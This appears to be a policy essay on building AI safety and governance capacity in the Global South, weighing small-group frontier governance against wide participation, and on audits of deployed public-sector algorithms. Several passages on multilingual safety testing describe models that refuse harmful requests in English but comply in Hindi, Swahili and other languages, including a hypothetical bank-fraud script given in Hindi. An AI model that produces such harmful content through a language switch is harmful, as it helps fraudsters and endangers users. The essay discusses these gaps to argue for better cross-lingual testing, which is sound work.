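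The Bogotá weekend was one of 17 local events in a competition run by Apart Research. It attracted 179 applicants for roughly 40 places, and its teams won four of the 13 awards and honourable mentions. Winners' places were divided by region, so the result does not show that Colombian teams were better than African or Asian ones. Gelves concludes that organisers' time was the main limit. He ran the event while working full-time and has no paid staff to help participants continue.

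There is less evidence on Southeast Asia. Participants in three Vietnamese cities entered Apart's competition and produced 17 projects, one of which earned an honourable mention. The Singapore AI Safety Hub is more permanent and runs several lines of research.

AI Safety Nepal wants to run the country's first AI safety fellowship. It has budgeted $5,527 for a five-week course and $5,500 for three months of mentoring afterwards. The total, about $11,000, is less than GovAI's stipend for one person. More than 70 people applied within a week to attend the group's opening event. In November 2026 the group still needed to raise $8,118, slightly more than Anthropic pays one fellow for two weeks.

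### Training for officials

Most of the programmes above train students and researchers, but a government may get results sooner by training officials it already employs. GovAI's remote, part-time policy course has a suitable format. It lasts 12 weeks and includes practical exercises, and 16 people completed it in 2025. GovAI planned a round for autumn 2026 aimed at US congressional and executive staff and think-tank researchers. Because the course is online, GovAI could probably offer a version to officials in Nairobi or Brasília without paying for travel.

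Training from UN agencies and universities has a broader purpose. CAIRN's *Centre for African AI Risk and Governance* lists the courses its founder has taken, including one on AI in government from UNESCO and Oxford's Saïd Business School and others on data protection, ethics and governance. Like the Indian government's training for officials, these courses do more to help a ministry buy and use AI than to help it test a frontier model.

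The University of Cape Town plans to offer a curriculum in AI diplomacy for African policymakers and workshops where people attack AI systems to find their weaknesses (*About the Hub*). Its *Impact & Outcomes* mentions training more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries and influencing policy in two or more African countries, but it is unclear whether these are results or targets.

Aid agencies fund related work. allAfrica's *A $3.7m Initiative Launches to Advance Ethical Ai in Africa and Asia* describes an alliance whose members include the British foreign ministry and a Canadian public research funder. The alliance will bring together developers, policymakers and researchers to study the social benefits and risks of AI in use. For example, an official could learn whether an AI tutor helps pupils.

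Governments made no firm promise of money for the training network that the UN's advisory body proposed in 2024.

### How many alumni work in governance, and where

GovAI gives the clearest employment figure, reporting that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are studying, hold temporary jobs or work in another field. The destinations it names include AISI, the US Senate, Google DeepMind and several British and American institutes.

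BlueDot's claim that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months is harder to interpret. If it applied to all 10,000 alumni, 2,500 people would have found such roles, over twice the number of full-time AI safety workers in the September 2025 estimate. BlueDot may be counting only recent graduates, or including part-time work and jobs in biosecurity.

These figures don't show how many people stayed in their own countries or returned to them. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 former fellows and the organisations they went to, none of which has its headquarters in Africa, Asia or Latin America. But ERA chose which fellows to display, so others may have gone home. BAISH's five placements don't show whether people stayed or left either, because someone can work for a foreign organisation from Buenos Aires.

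A simple count of researchers who left a country could mislead, as one Argentine researcher's career shows. PIBBSS reports that Agustín Martínez Suñé, a fellow in 2024, received a postdoctoral offer from a leading university as a direct result of its programme. He also began planning a scholarship for Argentina and became one of the two organisers of the University of Buenos Aires programme. If he took a post abroad, the count would include his departure but not the places Argentina gained for others.

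None of the reported results includes a comparison group of similar people who did not take part. Programmes choose applicants who already have good prospects, so some would have found the same jobs anyway. MATS surveyed 123 alumni about their work and what the fellowship had done for them. According to an analysis of the answers, successful alumni were more likely to reply, and alumni opinions of the fellowship are not a controlled estimate of its effect. The *Chilean AIS Hackathon Retrospective* found a statistically significant rise in interest in AI safety, but it relied on participants' memories of how interested they had been before the event.

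GovAI could run a better test inexpensively because it has already built a database of its alumni's careers. It could also follow finalists who narrowly missed a place and compare the share of each group working in governance two years later. Recording each person's country before and after would show whether the fellowship moves talent to the West.

### Emigration and the choice of subjects

A programme that prepares people for jobs in London can fail to add staff to their own governments. Gelves writes that most of Colombia's best technical AI safety specialists live abroad, so his strongest technical mentors could join only online. BAISH accepts emigration as a possible success, since it aims to place Argentines in useful posts "be it locally or abroad".

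Organisers have responded partly by creating places to work at home. AI Safety South Africa wants to make Cape Town a cheaper alternative to the British and American centres and to meet demand for safety researchers at African universities. BASE adds that without its programme, many of its recruits would probably work in industry on making AI more capable. This is a fair point where there are no local safety jobs, because a specialist who stayed would not be advising the government anyway. It is also an argument for funding local posts. The stipend of about $16,000 that GovAI pays a fellow for three months would fund a senior post at BAISH for five months.

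Another criticism is that these schemes export a Western agenda. ILINA's topics for 2025 give this some support. One was how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risks, ILINA's own priority, which assumes that those governments should be more concerned. ILINA began a later list with African policymaking and invited research on AI's effects in African countries, but it still asked for policies "aligned with AI safety objectives".

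Organisers argue that concern about advanced AI is not limited to the West. In *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, a Nigerian organiser complains that people politely question whether work done in Nigeria counts as AI safety. *Why Engaging with Global Majority AI Policy Matters* argues that countries need their own safeguards in case international rules fail, and that those safeguards should address local dangers such as state surveillance instead of copying European or American law. BASE argues that safety teams whose members have similar backgrounds are likely to overlook the same risks.

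Some programmes start from different concerns. DISC, a research centre at Manchester Metropolitan University, co-hosts a remote fellowship in critical AI policy with participants from Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas. The participants' subjects include the environment, misinformation and Indigenous approaches to policy.

Funding affects which subjects organisers can offer. BASE planned to raise money for AI ethics separately, so that donations to its Manifund appeal could fund work on existential risk. A group in Lagos that depends on the same donors may find it easier to fund a project on loss of control over AI than one on biased lending, even if its members think biased lending is more urgent.

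## Whether AI safety needs many countries or a few

People who train AI safety researchers in Lagos or Bogotá assume that the field needs specialists from many countries, but some governance researchers think a small forum should handle the most dangerous systems. Supporters of wide participation argue that it makes safety policy work better, and also that the people whom AI affects deserve a say in its rules. Some critics object to the agenda itself because they think governments pay too much attention to frontier models and too little to harmful systems already in use.

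### The case for a small group

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed dividing the AI summits into two tracks. In Track 1, leading AI countries would discuss the governance and safety of the most capable systems, and the main companies would take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would bring in more countries to discuss how AI can serve the public. The memo has 30 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Google DeepMind employees and Henry de Zoete, now a director of AISI, but they do not all endorse every recommendation.

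The argument for a small group has three premises. Only a few governments and companies can change how developers build and release frontier models. A small group can reach a definite agreement more easily than a hundred governments. Poorer countries can already discuss AI in general elsewhere, such as at the UN. In Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026), Velasco added that an AI superpower has little incentive to discuss national security with a country far behind it in AI.

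The suggested criteria for Track 1 include a country's AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, experts and regulation. On that basis, Velasco and colleagues list the US, China, India, the UK, the EU and 11 other countries as potential members. None is in Africa or Latin America, although Kenya belongs to the International Network. Summit hosting would rotate between regions, but only Track 1 countries could bid, so no African or Latin American government could host unless the list changed.

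Frontier development is concentrated, but that supports a much smaller group than 16. The list includes Spain and Italy, which have no frontier developer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the same reasoning further by proposing a treaty to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence. A council would govern the treaty, with only the US and China as members at first. They could add other states with significant power over AI development, but the proposal favours few parties so that the council can respond quickly.

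The evidence that small groups achieve more is weaker than it looks. Transformer treats Bletchley and Seoul as early versions of the small-group track because they produced definite commitments and the larger Paris summit did not. But Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile all signed at Bletchley, and the Seoul safety commitments came from companies. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi also chose broader agendas, so the number of countries and the subject changed together. The record supports keeping a summit to one subject, with the companies present, more than it supports leaving out Africa and Latin America.

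A small group also cannot make its strongest members cooperate, because having fewer members does not change the incentives of states or companies. Britain would be in Track 1, yet in June 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold models from AISI. Chesterman argues that states and companies hold different kinds of power over AI and may have little incentive to use it for a common purpose.

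Velasco and colleagues accept that a core group could seem elitist and that a few powerful members might dominate it. They recommend reviewing the entry criteria periodically, which would give excluded countries a chance to join.

### Whether wide participation makes safety policy work better

*The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a GovAI article Adan wrote before the Bletchley summit, made an early case for including more countries. Adan later co-wrote the two-track memo, so the two ideas do not come from opposing groups.

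Adan's main practical argument is that AI capabilities spread, so an agreement among today's leading countries will fail if developers elsewhere can later ignore it. For example, software for designing biological molecules needs comparatively little computing power, and if a single country lets someone publish a dangerous version, people everywhere can use it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that export controls on computing hardware matter less as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power. The short lag between closed and open-weight models on AISI's cyber tests also supports Adan's argument.

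However, this argument applies most strongly to countries where developers may soon build dangerous systems or where companies host them. A rule in Rwanda, for example, cannot stop people there from downloading a model that a company in Hangzhou has published. Countries like Rwanda can still help by reporting misuse and investigating crimes.

Adan also argues that countries are more likely to follow rules they helped write. Adan cites the failure of two treaties led by rich countries, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. These are poor examples because opposition within rich countries was a major cause of both failures. France left the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting treaty in 2012.

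Some rules written by small groups have spread widely. Adan mentions the global minimum tax on companies, which began in the OECD and the G20 and now involves more than 130 countries. The OECD's AI principles have 50 adherents, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, although the OECD has only 38 members.

Binding AI rules may not spread so easily. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing views. One is that the EU's privacy law spread because companies had to rebuild their data systems and it was then cheaper to use the new ones everywhere, but an AI company can sell the same model worldwide and give full safety documents only to its European customers. The other is that companies build many safeguards into the model itself, so varying them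 by market would cost too much and Europe's requirements would protect everyone. Both could be right, since a company can easily limit published risk assessments to Europe but can't easily do the same with training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

Rules copied from other countries can also fit badly. Okolo and Raji cite critics who warn that European-style laws may not suit countries with different economies, social norms and enforcement capacity. A country that helps draft the rules can at least point out if it has no regulator able to apply them.

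The best evidence for wide participation comes from testing models in different languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same 75 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Swahili, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages, or 35 out of 375 (9.3%). With only 75 requests, the true English rate could still be as high as about 4%. A machine translated the requests and a small model judged the answers, so some of the gap may come from errors in translation or judging. Llama 3.1 8B is also small and dates from 2024. But the Network's multilingual exercise and tests in Indian languages found a gap in the same direction.

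A few governments can find such failures in more of the world's languages by hiring fluent speakers. The Network tested Telugu without India as a member. Vij and colleagues explain that they chose languages in which the participating institutes had fluent speakers. But this method left out Hindi and Bengali, which hundreds of millions of people speak, while including Farsi and Cantonese. An Indian member would probably have made Hindi a priority.

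People who speak a language also notice problems that a translated test misses. In the same exercise, models often avoided direct refusals in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, where a blunt refusal would seem impolite. A tester who knew only the English scoring rules could misread these answers. This is a good reason to include local experts in testing, but it does not show that their governments need a vote on every safety rule.

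### Whether the people affected deserve a say

The fairness argument assumes that people should have a say in decisions that greatly affect them, and that decisions about frontier models greatly affect people in countries that do not build them. Evidence can test only the second premise, and there is good support for it. Renata Dwan of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance told a briefing in New Delhi that 40% of ChatGPT's users live in middle-income countries and that 40% use it for health advice, according to the trade publication DQ Channels.

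*New Global Governance Window* puts the moral premise in terms of the economist Amartya Sen's theory of development, which treats freedom as valuable in itself. On this view, excluding people from making the rules that shape their opportunities is a form of "unfreedom" and wrongs them even if the rules turn out well.

The fairness argument differs from the argument about effectiveness. If a dozen governments wrote an excellent rule that protected everyone in Bangladesh, someone who cared about fairness might still object that no Bangladeshi had a part in it, while someone who cared only about results would have no complaint. But if including Bangladesh delayed the rule by two years and an attack happened in the meantime, supporters of the fairness argument would have to say how much delay they would accept. Adan separates the ethical argument from the practical ones but grants that practical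 considerations matter too.

The moral premise also doesn't settle who should speak or how much influence each country should have. A government may represent its citizens badly, and one that uses AI to watch dissidents might use its seat to protect that practice. A country's influence could range from a chance to comment to a veto. Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024), in *Voice and Access in AI*, look for ways to give countries in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia more influence over AI and more use of it, while addressing the security and commercial concerns of the leading states. Because of those concerns, some access will remain restricted even if everyone accepts the moral premise.

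Track 1 members would set their own agenda, choose the hosts and run the steering committee for the whole series. Supporters of two tracks could reply that Track 2 and the UN dialogue already give every country a voice, but a Nigerian minister could use that voice to discuss AI in schools and still have no say on how much risk a company may take with a new model.

Attending a summit also does not guarantee influence over it. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* found that civil society and academics had only a limited role in shaping what the summits discussed and decided. During the UN dialogue, two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, asked for stronger participation by the Global South and raised concerns about unequal access to resources and the concentration of power in companies (CADE's *Global South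 groups call for greater equity in international AI governance*).

In their study of AI evaluations, Adan and colleagues offer a way to tell real influence from nominal influence. An evaluator with "content authority" supplies tasks, data or languages, while one with "framework authority" decides what counts as harm, how to score answers and how to analyse results. Kenya's work on the joint tests gave it content authority. The same distinction applies to summits, where a delegate may add an example to a text whose subject and terms others have already set.

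### The objection to the frontier agenda

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue that the new government institutes watch frontier models while systems that already decide who gets welfare or medical attention go unexamined. They searched for independent audits and assessments of such systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than 20 published in the past decade. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 known algorithms, though nobody knows how many are still in use. By contrast, a British government study counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK.

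Their most striking case is a system in an unnamed Latin American country that scores 3.9 million children for risk. Its developers reported an accuracy measure of 0.94 out of 1. That figure measures how well the system ranks all the children, most of whom were never in danger. At the threshold that triggers an alert, the system missed 27% of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data contained none. The audit finished in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published the report.

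An audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospitals when patients are getting worse, found that it performed very differently for men and women. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of the men it flagged had the predicted outcome, compared with 39% of the women. In that age group, it also missed a larger share of at-risk women than at-risk men. Testing a frontier model's ability to write malware would not have found either problem.

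Galdon Clavell and Magaard's claims about the International Network are less reliable. They count 11 members, but the Network has 10. They describe Kenya and Singapore as its two members from the Global South, although Singapore is a high-income country. They also call the *International AI Safety Report* the Network's first report, but Britain commissioned it separately.

The Network's own publications contradict the critics' claim that the institutes examine only frontier models' safety, in areas such as biological and cyber risks, loss of control and election interference. The multilingual exercise covered privacy and ordinary crime. The later test of AI agents covered fraud and data leaks, with tasks translated into eight languages besides English, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). But both exercises tested general-purpose models in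 artificial tasks, and neither examined a welfare or hospital system in use, so the central complaint still holds.

They propose that development banks, foundations and governments require independent audits of the AI systems they fund. They think the shortage of audits comes more from a lack of paid demand than a lack of skill. They have a stake in this conclusion, because both work for Eticas, which earns money from audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an auditors' association. Some of their own evidence points to a different cause, which is auditors' lack of power. Amnesty International had enough money to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, but the authorities refused it access. The child-welfare auditors had money and data but no power to publish.

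The advice to "evaluate impacts, not models" suits systems that make thousands of similar decisions, because auditors can compare the predictions with what happened. It works poorly for rare disasters such as an AI-assisted pandemic, because nobody has outcome data and waiting for some would defeat the purpose of testing. A government therefore needs capability tests for rare disasters as well as audits. The two can compete for staff and money, but the amounts in most countries are so small that funding one need not mean cutting the other.

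Some researchers want to broaden the agenda without dropping frontier safety. Transformer reports that Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, planned to launch a Global South research network on AI safety with partners at the New Delhi summit.

### A model that is safe in English and fails in Hindi

Suppose an American company releases a new closed model that refuses when a user asks in English for a phone script to impersonate a bank official. If the user asks in Hindi, the model gives a warning and then a usable script. The multilingual exercise found this pattern in several languages, including Telugu.

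The developer has the best chance of finding the failure before release, if it tests Hindi thoroughly. AISI might find it if the developer grants early access. Indian researchers could find it after release with an ordinary account. If none of them finds it, the police may learn of it from victims.

The people most likely to lose money are Hindi speakers in India, but the power to require a fix lies mainly outside India. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a model whose safeguards had failed, but it acted over cyberattacks and might not act over fraud in India. The European Commission can order changes to a model sold in Europe, though its law deals with serious risks there. India can complain, publicise the failure or threaten to block the service, but it cannot order the developer to retrain the model.

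| Position | Who would probably find the failure | Who could require a fix | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group handles frontier risk | The developer or a member's institute | Mainly the US; India could press the company as a Track 1 member | Members treat fraud in Hindi as a minor issue |
| Wide participation improves safety | Indian testers, perhaps before release | The same governments, with better evidence | The developer ignores the finding |
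| The people affected deserve a say | Indian testers or users | India, if other governments agree to give it that power | Officials do not speak for the victims |
| Deployed systems come first | Auditors of a bank's or clinic's chatbot | The bank, clinic or funder, by contract | The criminal uses the model directly, so no audit covers it |

Under the two-track proposal, the outcome would depend partly on the victims' nationality. India is on the suggested list, so its officials could raise the failure with the company directly. If the same failure occurred in Yoruba, Nigerian officials would not have that access because Nigeria is not on the list.

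The case changes if the Hindi version of the model also gives useful help with a biological weapon. An attacker anywhere could then translate the request into Hindi and use the answer to harm people in Ohio. The small group would have a selfish reason to pay for Hindi testing, even if it did not care about fairness.

### What middle powers could do together

Countries without a frontier developer have written many AI rules, but few that bind the companies. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, as of July 2026. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated, though South Korea did require them to assess risks. Almost none of the bodies that test models could act on what they found.

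Pooled testing is the most practical way for countries to work together, because it builds on what the International Network already does. Each country could supply speakers of its languages and examples of local misuse, and share the cost of secure computers and specialist staff. For the Hindi case, India could design and score the test while Singapore or Britain ran it. Adan and colleagues add that partners need control over priorities, methods, publication and continuity, or the poorer partners will go on supplying data for other people's tests. Britain has begun a narrower version. Its technology secretary said in April 2026 that it would work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters.

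The same countries could prepare for emergencies. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) proposes that they share information about threats and support cross-border response teams. It also suggests Switzerland, Singapore and the UK as hosts for informal channels during a crisis. The existing Network is a starting point, but its members did not design it for political action.

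Joint procurement could give companies more reason to act on safety test results. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends shared purchasing, standards and verification. A group of governments could, for instance, write one contract that required a model to pass safety tests in all their main languages and required the company to report incidents and make repairs by a deadline. A company would find it harder to ignore 15 health ministries than one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes that democracies close their markets to AI agents without safety certificates. That would cover private customers too, but it would require new laws and a willingness to go without popular services.

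Building a rival frontier model would be much harder. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could build one by combining computing power, talent and data. It estimates that the US controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and all other countries 10%. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers can come close to that. It advises these countries to concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where security and control matter more than price.

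The main obstacle to any of these plans is that each country can often do better alone in the short term. After Anthropic restricted Mythos, the EU negotiated its own access. A company or the US government could offer one member of a joint boycott early access or investment to leave, which would weaken the others' bargaining position. Chatham House warns that siding with a superpower does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, but a government facing an immediate cyberattack may take the offer anyway.

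Some middle powers may also prefer American leadership. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called at the June 2026 G7 summit for a US-led coalition, and that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the US could lead one. The US is also a member of the International Network, and could object if the other members used it to pressure American companies.

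Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, doubts that middle powers can constrain frontier developers at all. He cites repeated delays in implementing the EU's AI Act and American hostility to foreign rules, and thinks these countries should concentrate on how people and organisations use AI. His argument is stronger against laws that try to control development in California than against joint testing and purchasing, which govern what a country buys and uses. For example, a shared Hindi test would still need funding, but it would not need a treaty or the US government's consent once a model was on sale.
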